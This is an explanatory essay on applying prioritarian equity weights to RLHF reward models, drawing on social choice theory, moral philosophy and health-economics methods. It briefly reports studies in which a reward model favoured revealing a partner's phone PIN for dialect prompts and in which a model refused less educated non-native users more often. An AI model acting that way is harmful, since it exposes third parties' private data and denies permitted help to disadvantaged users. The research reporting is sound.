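# Equity weights and prioritarian aggregation for reward models serving unequal groups

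## Reward models, unequal groups and the idea of equity weights

An equity weight is a multiplier on a benefit that depends on who receives it. A health service that gives patients from deprived areas a weight of 1.5 counts a year of healthy life gained by one of them as a year and a half. Health economists have worked on such weights because a treatment budget rarely helps everyone equally. The same idea can apply to training AI systems. A company that trains one language model for everybody has to combine the preferences of people who differ in language, schooling and income, and any way of combining them determines, explicitly or implicitly, how much each person's gains count. Much of the combining happens in the reward model, a function that scores how good a response is. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses.

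### How choices become a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes its writing fluent but not necessarily helpful. Developers therefore add another stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

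The usual statistical model of the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice of a response y⁺ over a response y⁻ adds log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) to the loss, and this term shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

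Developers then train the policy, meaning the AI system itself, seen as a rule π that assigns probabilities to responses. The training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving. If the optimisation is perfect, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)). Because the reward is in the exponent, small differences in score can produce large differences in behaviour when β is large.

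### Pooling is already an aggregation rule

The standard loss does not depend on who made a choice, so fitting a reward model treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. When annotators disagree because they want or need different things, fitting also acts as an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one ranking.

Under idealised conditions it is possible to say which rule. Suppose that the comparisons are so plentiful that the true proportion of people preferring each response to each other one is known, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give every response any score at all. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted reward then ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is its average chance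 of beating another response, with the opponent drawn at random from the candidates for that prompt. The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores r*, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r*(y) − r*(z))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r*(y) for every response, so ranking responses by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward. Actual training meets neither condition, because comparisons are sparse and a single set of parameters has to score every prompt. The theorem describes what the method tends towards rather than any particular company's reward model.

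In an invented example of how this can affect a minority, people ask a chatbot how to appeal against a refused benefit claim. Response A is complete and dense, while response B explains the steps in plain words. Utility here means task success, the share of users who file a correct appeal.

| Group | Share of users | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong readers | 70% | 90% | 75% |
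| Weak readers | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All users | 100% | 72% | 70.5% |

If everyone reliably picks the response that works better for their own group, A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and its reward comes out 0.85 points higher. Weak readers stand to gain 30 percentage points from B, twice what strong readers stand to lose, but a choice between two responses carries no record of that. Suppose B worked even better for weak readers and brought them to 80 per cent. Average success would now favour B, by 76.5 per cent to 72, and yet not one choice would change, nor would the reward. (People may choose less consistently when little is at stake, in which case some trace of intensity survives in the proportions. How much survives is a question about the limits of preference data.)

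Policy training can then widen the split. If the starting model gave A and B equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy produces A 70 per cent of the time, matching the annotators' split. If β is 5, it produces A about 99 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that many deployments also replace each divided vote with the majority's choice before any fitting. A 70–30 split then enters the data as unanimous.

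The ranking depends on the set of candidates as well as on the people. Suppose the example also included two slightly clumsy paraphrases of B, and 95 per cent of annotators preferred the original B to either of them. A would still beat each rival 70 per cent of the time, for a score of 0.70, but B's average would rise to 0.73. B would overtake A although nobody's view of A and B had changed. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda rule is sensitive to such near-copies, and text generators produce many of them. So the weight that a group's preferences carry in a pooled reward model depends partly on which responses happen to be sampled, which hardly reflects a considered view about fairness.

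The claim that pooling harms minorities in particular has less support from experiments than from theory. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed or technical answers. They fitted one reward model to the choices of three-quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. The model agreed with the best-served group 56.2 per cent of the time and with the other two about 41 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 46.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The simulation shows a single score fitting conflicting groups unequally. The paper calls the two worse-served groups minorities, but because all three were the same size, the result cannot show that a group's small size causes it to be served worse.

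### QALYs, equity weights and four moral positions

Health economists face a similar problem when they add up benefits across patients. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score for health quality, where full health scores 1. Five years at a quality of 0.8 make four QALYs. A standard evaluation adds up QALYs regardless of who receives them, and an equity weight changes the sum by making a QALY count for more or less depending on the recipient.

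Such a weight can be direct, when somebody assigns it to a group, as with the 1.5 for deprived areas. It can also be indirect, when it follows from how well the group is doing now and a social welfare function, which is a formula that ranks whole distributions of utility (Atkinson's is the best known). Language models have no agreed counterpart of the QALY. Task success can stand in for it in an example, but a reward score cannot, because it measures what people chose rather than how much the choice benefited them.

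Four moral positions give different verdicts on the two responses.

A utilitarian adds up utility and counts each unit the same whoever receives it. This favours A in the table, by 72 per cent to 70.5 per cent.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is, but it does not specify how much more. Moving from A to B lowers the strong readers' average success by 10.5 points and raises the weak readers' by 9, so any weight above about 1.17 on the weak readers' gains favours B.

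An egalitarian holds that inequality is bad in itself, however well off people are. The gap between the groups is 60 points under A and 15 under B, which gives an egalitarian a reason to prefer B. But most egalitarians also care about the total and would want to know how much the narrower gap reduces it.

Maximin picks the option that makes the worst-off person or group as well off as possible. It chooses B, since 60 per cent is higher than 30, and it would still choose B even if the strong readers' success with B fell to 31 per cent. Machine learning papers often call this rule "egalitarian", which can lead readers to confuse it with the view just described.

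A pooled reward model can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can miss the utilitarian answer because choices do not record how much people gain, which better measurement of the gains would fix. It can also give the utilitarian answer and still be open to the objection that it neglects the people who are worst off, and only this objection calls for an equity weight.

### Two meanings of "worse off"

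In the example, the weak readers are worse off because the chatbot serves them badly. They may or may not be poor, ill or powerless. "Worse off" can mean that the model gives a group worse answers or that its members are disadvantaged in life, and whoever sets an equity weight needs to specify which of these it tracks.

Language models can be less accurate when the same question is written in a different variety of English. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English and tested three models on them. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly in standard American English. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points in Singaporean English and 7.7 points in African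 American English. Of the six varieties, the drop was largest for Singaporean English in every combination of model and test.

Giving more weight to groups that receive worse service would therefore put speakers of Singaporean English first. But Singapore is one of the richest countries per head, and weighting by disadvantage in life would more plausibly favour many African American speakers, whose losses were smaller. The study is only an illustration, because it contains no income data, its models are small or dated, and its rewriting software overuses rare dialect features as a stress test. Many Singaporeans would also type such a question in standard English.

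The choice between the two meanings affects how long the weights last and whom they favour. Weights based on how well the model serves a group can shrink as that service improves. Weights based on disadvantage could remain indefinitely, because a group may still be poor after the model learns its dialect. They would also favour a poor user whom the model already serves well over a rich user whom it serves badly.

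### How unevenly language models serve people

Recent measurements leave little doubt that service is uneven, though most don't directly measure disadvantage in life. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison of languages. It gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 150 articles in 18 languages and the same questions about them. Questions and answers were always in English, so only the language of the article varied. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with a reference answer. On the harder questions, the models averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 less across 16 other languages, a drop of about 17 per cent. With Portuguese, which served as a separate baseline, the drop was 0.061.

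The pattern across languages matters more for equity weights than the average does. Ayacucho Quechua, Aymara and Fon scored lowest, at 0.059, 0.048 and 0.043 below Portuguese. In a small side test on 36 questions, giving the models the article raised their scores by 0.147 in English but only 0.006 in Fon, so a Fon text was almost useless to them. Swahili scored 0.016 above Portuguese, although most Swahili speakers live in countries far poorer than Portugal or Brazil. Claude Sonnet 5 had both the highest English score and the largest gap, so a better average does not by itself make the service more even.

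In all of this, "worse off" means badly served. The articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, which was chosen because professional translators had put the same texts into languages that other tests leave out. Religious articles are not typical of what people ask about, but the languages ranked similarly on a second collection of texts. Human judges preferred the answers based on better-resourced languages in 61.6 per cent of the pairs where they expressed a preference, though they agreed poorly with one another when rating single answers.

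Users who write to a model in English as a second language face a related problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese prompts into English at set levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight (downloadable) models. They rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on aspects of writing such as organisation and vocabulary. A one-point rise on one aspect was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, compared with 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Spelling and grammar mistakes seldom carried over into the responses, but poor organisation and thin vocabulary did. The study again measures service, and its prompts only imitate non-native writing. Another language model did the grading, and its scores correlated moderately (0.55) with human ratings.

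Those gaps concern finished models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the reward models themselves. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used rule-based software to translate them into African American Language, their term for the variety that Pan and colleagues call African American English. All 17 reward models then picked the preferred response less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN, and the reward model favoured a refusal in mainstream English but the response that revealed the number in dialect.

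A gap at this stage matters especially for equity weights, because weighting a reward that misrepresents a group's preferences would amplify the error. The same study gives some reason for caution about the size of the gap. All 17 reward models scored mainstream responses above their machine-translated counterparts, but only six did so on average for pairs of texts written by people, so the translation software may account for part of the effect. The accuracy figures measure how well reward models serve a dialect, although the researchers chose that dialect because its speakers face discrimination.

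In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each question and varied the person's education, English and country. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not show this rise in refusals, but all three models gave less accurate answers to less educated users on a test of common misconceptions. The experiment sorts users by signs of disadvantage in life and then measures how well the models serve them, as one would need to do to learn how far disadvantage and poor service overlap. But the models are now several generations old, and language models wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers concede may be caricatures.

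### The proposal and its nearest precedents

The proposal is to deliberately build the weights into the training target. Developers would estimate how much each group gains from a response, multiply each gain by a weight that favours the worse off, and train the policy on the weighted total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, which attaches a welfare weight w to each person's utility u and maximises the sum of w × u over everyone the system affects. The framework can also cap the harm to any group, and it includes maximin as a special case. It takes the weights as given and works for any set that adds up to one.

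Whether such weights are a good idea depends on three questions. The first is how a given weight would change the training target, and whether the resulting policy would differ noticeably from one trained without weights. The second is whether anybody can elicit the weights. Health economists ask members of the public how much total health they would give up for a fairer distribution, but it is unclear whether people can answer the same question about help from a chatbot. The third is whether a developer or a public body could publicly defend the result to the users whose preferences would count for less, as well as to those who would benefit.

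Several research groups have built something close to the technical part. The nearest precedent is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), in which a reward model predicted a separate score for each participant and a single parameter controlled how the scores were combined, ranging from their mean to their minimum. The researchers drew the parameter at random during training so that the model would see the whole range. Nobody asked the public what its value should be. When people compared the outputs under three settings, the researchers found no clear difference, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, even the plain average already seemed to help the participants who agreed least. This result is a warning for the whole proposal, since a morally important weight can make little difference to what a model writes.

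The theoretical paper *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares training on several parties' feedback under a utilitarian rule, a rule that protects the worst-off party, and Nash welfare, which balances the two aims. The amount of data needed grows at the same rate under all three, so the choice between them is mainly a moral one.

Two other methods are similar to equity weighting but not the same. *APPA* (2026) gives more influence during training to groups that the model has served badly so far, and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. An algorithm computes these weights from the training record, based only on how well the model has served each group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires the reward model to predict preferences equally well for every group. This constrains accuracy but does not solve the aggregation problem. A reward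 model could predict the strong and the weak readers' choices equally well and still give A the higher score.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, current to December 2026, found no reward model trained with equity weights elicited from the public. The searches relied mostly on excerpts and did not cover news or company announcements, so an unpublished or commercial attempt may exist.

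## Moral arguments for and against extra weight for the worse off

Egalitarians and prioritarians often recommend the same choice, and many philosophers have conflated the two views. Parfit (1995) distinguished them in *Equality or Priority?*. Egalitarians object to inequality itself. Prioritarians do not, because they think the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how badly off that person is, and would be the same if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where climbers struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

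### Equality, priority and levelling down

Parfit imagines a world divided by an ocean that nobody has yet crossed, with half its people at level 100 and half at 200. One might think it better if everyone were at 140, although the average would fall from 150. An egalitarian would say this is better because it removes the gap between the two halves. A prioritarian would say it is better because the 40 units each person at 100 gains matter more than the 60 units each person at 200 loses.

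Prioritarians and egalitarians disagree when a change widens the gap but harms nobody. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises weak readers' success at a task from 30 per cent to 31, and strong readers' success from 60 per cent to 90. Everyone gains, so a prioritarian has no reason to object, but an egalitarian does, because the gap has grown from 30 points to 59. Most egalitarians also value the gains and would release the new version anyway, but one who cared enough about the gap would keep the old one. Developers may well face this choice, because in da Silva and Eicher's comparison of languages, the model with the best English score also had the widest gap.

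Now suppose that a fault in the new version cuts strong readers' success from 90 per cent to 31. Nobody is better off, but the inequality has gone, so an egalitarian has to call this an improvement in one respect. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. His own example is blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but adds that equality is not all that matters. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, grants that the objection is not decisive but thinks it has considerable force.

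Some egalitarians avoid it by treating inequality as a wrong that somebody commits rather than as a bad state of affairs. On one version of this view, nobody has to correct the unequal talents people are born with, but anyone who hands out a good should hand it out equally. A developer hands out a good, so this view gives it a reason to serve all users equally well, whatever their circumstances outside the chatbot.

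Parfit writes that we can only use our judgement to decide how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh a smaller one to the worse off. He also insists on units of equal benefit, so that a rise from 99 to 100 helps a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Money is not such a unit, since an extra pound usually benefits a poor person more, which already gives a utilitarian a reason to redistribute it. Success rates may not be either. If winning a benefit appeal changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's, part of the apparent case for an equity weight is a reason to measure benefits properly.

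### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The best-known formal argument for simply adding up benefits comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he derived a sum from assumptions about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version that needs little mathematics. The theorem ranks prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three premises:

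1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory. Any two prospects are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same third prospect into both never changes which is better (the independence axiom). No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it.
2. The moral ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory as well.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This premise is called ex ante Pareto.

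Take two people, Ann and Bob, and set each one's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Utility here is a number that represents how a person's good ranks gambles. Let V(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome with Ann at a and Bob at b, and let V(0, 0) be 0. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails leaves both at 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and leaves Bob at 0, while tails gives Bob b and leaves Ann at 0. Ann has an even chance of the same gain in both tosses, and so does Bob. By ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good, and premise 2 then gives

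½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

It follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When a choice affects only Ann, ex ante Pareto also makes the moral ranking follow Ann's own ranking of risks, so V(a, 0) has to be a fixed multiple of a. The same holds for Bob, and the result is

V(a, b) = w_A × a + w_B × b

The theorem does not fix the multipliers w_A and w_B, so a direct equity weight of 1.5 for some group is compatible with all three premises. But it violates a further principle, impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. A group with a fixed weight of 1.5 would keep it even after becoming better off than everyone else. A weight that falls as the group's well-being rises can satisfy impartiality, but then moral value is no longer a plain sum of well-being.

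Getting from here to utilitarianism also requires the assumption that utility measures well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem gives no reason to think so. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a combined utility of 4.47, compared with 3.16 for a pair with 10 and 0. A prioritarian can therefore accept every premise and deny only that utility rises in proportion to well-being. But they must then accept a particular view of prudence. The curve that favours the worse off also determines the right attitude to risk within a single life, so an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is a bad gamble for anyone, and everyone has to be equally cautious.

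Parfit instead rejects ex ante Pareto. Ex ante judgements concern people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post judgements concern the outcomes they end up with. In one of his cases, either Tom is at level 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, with equal probability. We can raise either the man at 10 to 20 or the man at 80 to 91. Each man's expected level is 50 if we help the worse-off man and 50.5 if we help the better-off man. Ex ante Pareto favours helping the better-off man, because that improves both men's prospects. Parfit favours helping the worse-off man. We know that one of them is at 10, and he thinks it makes no moral difference that we don't know which. He thinks ex ante Pareto seems compelling because it resembles a much safer principle, that we should not do what will actually be worse for everyone.

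In the proof, such a prioritarian accepts the comparison of the coin tosses but rejects the later step, which makes the moral ranking match Ann's ranking of risks. Many egalitarians would already object to the comparison, because if a and b are equal, one toss always leaves Ann and Bob level with each other and the other never does. Apart from any concern for the worse off, ex ante and ex post criteria can be combined when the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty more generally, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's result fails to extend to that case for essentially the same reason. Developers seldom have given probabilities for how a new model will affect millions of people.

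*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) nonetheless cites Harsanyi to justify training a reward model on the population's average utility. It infers utilities from choices between pairs of responses, on a scale set by how consistently people choose, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles. The theorem does not show that these scales agree, let alone that people who choose consistently benefit a lot. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on everyone's behalf and arrives at a weighted sum with unspecified weights. Equal weighting in a reward model is therefore a further moral assumption, even if one accepts Harsanyi's premises.

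### One person facing a risk

If ex ante Pareto can be rejected for Tom and Ted, a prioritarian has to explain what happens when only one person is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, built an objection on such cases. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, illustrate it with a choice between living in the city and living in the country:

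| Welfare | Disabled child | Able-bodied child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 50 |
| Country | 20 | 90 |

In one version there are two siblings, one disabled and one able-bodied, who must live together. In the other there is a single child, with an even chance of turning out either way. A stranger has to choose. The country has the higher average in both versions, 55 against 45. A prioritarian with steep enough weights picks the city in both, for the same reason and with equal force. (Taking logarithms of welfare is steep enough to give this result, while taking square roots is not.)

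Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the two versions differ morally. If the single child grows up in the country and turns out to be disabled, the stranger can tell her that the move gave her the best expected life. The stranger has no such answer for the disabled sibling, who lost out so that somebody already better off could gain more. They argue that prioritarians, by treating the cases alike, ignore that both of the single child's possible futures are hers.

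Parfit replies with a case involving two people, Tom and Ted. Otsuka agrees that we should help whichever of them is badly off, even though the other option would have given Tom better prospects. If pointing to those prospects does not satisfy Tom when Ted is also affected, Parfit sees no reason why it should when Tom is alone. Otsuka responds that two people have competing claims, and that the other option is certain to favour someone better off over someone badly off. Parfit answers that a consideration that justifies an act when its effect is certain should also justify it when the effect is only likely. He adds that people choosing for someone whose wishes they do not know should often be more cautious than that person would have to be.

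Agmon and Hitchens suggest a more conciliatory reply, that prioritarians can also value autonomy. What the single child would choose for herself then counts in favour of the country, whereas the siblings have no joint choice to respect. Otsuka and Voorhoeve tried to rule this out by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens argue that the welfare figures then depend on an objective-list theory, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, so prioritarians who reject such theories can ignore the example.

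Cases without any inequality can also count in favour of priority. Parfit compares a world in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one in which a billion people each suffer for a minute. The first seems clearly worse, even though the second contains slightly more suffering in total and everyone within each world is equally badly off. Priority explains why, whereas total suffering and equality do not. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, O'Brien (2026) examines a case that Otsuka himself discovered and that priority seems to handle better than equality.

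The objection applies only in a limited way to reward models, because strong and weak readers are different people with conflicting interests, and in such conflicts Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse off. Their argument matters more when a single user might receive either a good or a bad answer from the same policy. It gives a reason to base the extra weight on how well people can expect to be served, rather than on each bad answer.

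### Weights that follow rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak favours the worse off in another way, by giving people weights according to their place in the distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains her theory before criticising part of it. The calculation starts from the level that everybody reaches. It then adds each further improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the share of people who enjoy that improvement and r is a function that shrinks shares below one. One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p². In the benefit-appeal example, where 70 per cent of users are strong readers, the two responses score

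A: 30 + 0.7² × (90 − 30) = 59.4

B: 60 + 0.7² × (75 − 60) = 67.35

Without the square, the same sums give the plain averages, and A wins. Squaring makes each weak reader's success count about 2.4 times as much as each strong reader's, whether weak readers are at 30 or 89 per cent, as long as strong readers are ahead. If weak readers overtook them by one point, the extra weight would pass to the strong readers. A prioritarian would give nearly equal weights to groups at 89 and 90 per cent, which seems more sensible when the gap is so small.

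Unlike Parfit, Buchak explains where the weights come from. She imagines people choosing a rule for society from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone. Because the rule will affect others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she thinks they should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The relatively worse off then get the weight that a cautious person gives to the worse possible outcomes of a gamble. The theory rejects Harsanyi's independence axiom. It also uses the same function for one person's risks and for the distribution among many people, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve's complaint applies to it too. People may also disagree about how much caution is reasonable, and veil-of-ignorance experiments can help to show this.

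Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances. To use it when choosing principles for a whole society, people behind the veil would have to know how many members each social class would have under each principle. He finds it implausible that anyone could know this, and argues that the moral ideals behind such a choice rule out using the information even if they had it. He allows that rank-based weights may suit narrower questions. Dividing a chatbot's benefits could be one, since a developer can at least estimate how many people are in each group it serves.

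### Priority over health or a reward score

All these arguments concern how well people's lives go. Health economists apply weights to health, which is one part of a good life, and a reward score covers a much smaller part. Applying the arguments to parts of lives needs a separate defence. Suppose that well-being were the sum of health and income, and that one person had 20 units of health and 80 of income while another had 50 of each. They would be equally well off, but a rule that adds up the square roots of people's health would count an extra unit of health for the first person about 1.6 times as much as for the second.

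Parfit considers a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring so little relief that everyone involved would prefer the holiday. Someone who still puts the treatment first gives priority to urgent needs rather than to people who are worse off. Parfit does not find this absurd, but he sets it aside as a different view.

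Prioritarianism therefore gives no extra weight to a rich user whom a chatbot serves badly, although that user's gains still count. Two other arguments support the rich user better. The need may be urgent, as when somebody describes stroke symptoms in a dialect that the model misinterprets. Fairness may also require a company that offers one service to everyone to make it work equally well for everyone. Fairness is a good reason to fix the defect, but it does not show that a rich user's gain should count for more than anyone else's.

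Defenders of health weights can answer that a health service distributes health and cannot inspect whole lives, and that illness often makes other parts of life go badly too. This defence depends on how closely the good being distributed tracks how well the rest of a person's life goes. For language models that link looks weak, since the results for Swahili and Singaporean English suggest that how well a model serves people is a poor guide to how well off they are overall.

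John Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods", such as income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. This measure is broader than health and easier to verify publicly than well-being. He allowed inequalities in these goods only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such principles apply to AI systems that help to decide who gets bail, credit or welfare, because these decisions shape people's life chances. On that basis, there is a plausible case for favouring disadvantaged users when a system explains a benefit appeal, but not when it recommends a film, however badly its recommendations suit some group.

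### Harmful and costly preferences

A group's reward can also be low because of what its members ask for. Suppose 5 per cent of users want help with abusing strangers. Their average reward is 10 if the model refuses and 60 if it complies. Compliance lowers everyone else's average reward from 80 to 75, since some of them become targets. The plain average favours refusal because, averaged over all users, the others' loss is 4.75 points and the group's gain is 2.5. But any weight above 1.9 on the group favours compliance, as does maximin.

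A prioritarian can reply that reward is not well-being, and that a bully who doesn't get his way may be no worse off in any sense that matters. This reply is weaker if well-being consists in getting what one wants. Harsanyi, who defined welfare by preferences, later excluded malicious preferences from the sum. The framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues permits another safeguard, a limit on how much any group may be harmed.

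Exclusions are also risky, because whoever writes them decides whose low scores count. A majority could label as harmful any questions about contraception, leaving a religion or organising a strike, and the people asking them would lose their extra weight where the model serves them worst. An exclusion is easier to defend if it is based on injury to other people rather than disapproval. It should also apply to the request, not the person. A poor person who wants to harass a neighbour still has a claim to priority when asking about a benefit appeal.

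The case for giving extra weight to people whose preferences are expensive to satisfy depends largely on whether they are responsible for those preferences. Parfit orders causes of inequality from most to least a matter of luck: windfalls, fertile soil, inborn talent, effort and choice. Many people think that differences in effort justify unequal rewards, and most egalitarians don't object to inequalities that people have chosen. Parfit notes that one could treat even a dislike of hard work as bad luck. His priority view, as he states it, makes no exception for choice. A language with little written text may be expensive to support, but nobody chooses a mother tongue, so its speakers have a claim to extra weight on almost any of these views. Users who are dissatisfied with anything less than the slowest and most expensive model have a weaker claim.

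Arguably, even demanding users should keep their full weight, because the calculation already includes what others lose when computing time goes to them. A lower weight would count that loss against the demanding users twice. The opposing argument is that these users count as worse off because they are dissatisfied. If dissatisfaction counts, people can gain priority by raising their standards, which leaves less for others. This is a serious problem for a reward score, which can fall when users become harder to please even though the help they receive has not changed. A measure of task success is less exposed to this problem, because whether an appeal is filed correctly does not depend on how the user feels about the answer.

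## How health economists calculate equity weights

The moral arguments for giving priority to the worse off don't determine how strong that priority should be, and Parfit thought only judgement could settle it. A health service that judged every case afresh would soon make inconsistent decisions, so health economists have looked for ways to apply one judgement consistently. A group at the University of York developed distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA), which applies weights only at the last step. Analysts first estimate how much health each social group gains or loses from a programme, then check whether the choice depends on weights. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found 28 eligible studies that had applied the method by August 2025.

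*Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) teaches the method through a worked example, the English bowel cancer screening programme. *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes* (Asaria, Griffin and colleagues, 2015) presents the same case as research.

### Who gains and who pays

The National Health Service (NHS) launched the programme in 2006, posting a test kit every two years to people aged 60 to 74. Among the first 2.6 million people invited, 61 per cent took part in the least deprived areas and 35 per cent in the most deprived. The researchers compared four options: no screening, the standard programme, and the standard programme with either of two reminder letters. A universal reminder would go to everyone, cost £3.50 a person and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. A targeted reminder would cost £7 a person and raise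 uptake among recipients by 12 points. It would go to about half the people invited, those in the poorest 40 per cent of areas and in the fifth of areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. The researchers based these figures on similar schemes and set them so that the two letters would cost about the same in total and have the same overall effect on uptake, but help different people.

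The analysis starts from a baseline, the distribution of health without the programme. The usual measure is quality-adjusted life expectancy, the number of QALYs a newborn can expect over a lifetime. In this case it ranged from 60.2 for men in the most deprived fifth of areas to 74.8 for women in the least deprived. The baseline covers the whole population, not only the people invited for screening, because the money could have been spent on anyone.

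To estimate the gains from screening, the researchers next simulated a million 30-year-olds, divided them into 20 subgroups by sex, deprivation and the ethnic mix of their area, and followed them through life. Healthier subgroups gained more, partly because they returned the kits more often. They also lived longer after a cancer was caught early, because they were less likely to die of something else.

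The analysts then subtracted the opportunity cost, which is the health the money would have produced elsewhere. They assumed that the NHS loses one QALY for every £20,000 it diverts from other care. Standard screening cost £72 million over the simulated lifetimes, or 3,600 QALYs, and each subgroup bore a share in proportion to its size. A subgroup with 10 per cent of the population therefore had 360 QALYs subtracted from its gains from screening. Asaria and colleagues call this equal sharing convenient but not based on evidence. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, point out that a programme that seems to favour the poor may do the opposite if its money comes from services on which they rely more than others do.

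Opportunity costs also explain most of the difference between the two reminders. Before opportunity costs, the universal reminder added 47,966 QALYs per million people compared with no screening, and the targeted one added 47,688, a difference of only 278. But the targeted reminder cost £15.7 million more once tests and treatment were included, which meant another 783 QALYs lost elsewhere. The net gain was 42,642 QALYs for the universal reminder and 41,581 for the targeted one.

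Finally, someone must decide which differences in health are unfair. For example, women live longer than men, and one might not consider that unfair. In that case, analysts estimate what each woman's health would be if she were a man from the same kind of area, which lowers the figure for women in the most deprived areas from 63.2 to 60.2. Only the remaining differences count as inequality. Anyone who thinks people are responsible for the results of their own choices can remove the differences caused by those choices in the same way, before calculating any weight.

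### Choices that need no weights

Often the fairer option also produces more health, so there is no need to trade one for the other. Cookson and colleagues give the example of vaccination programmes in poorer countries, which can deliver a lot of health per pound and mostly help disadvantaged people. Expensive hospital treatments in the same countries may do neither.

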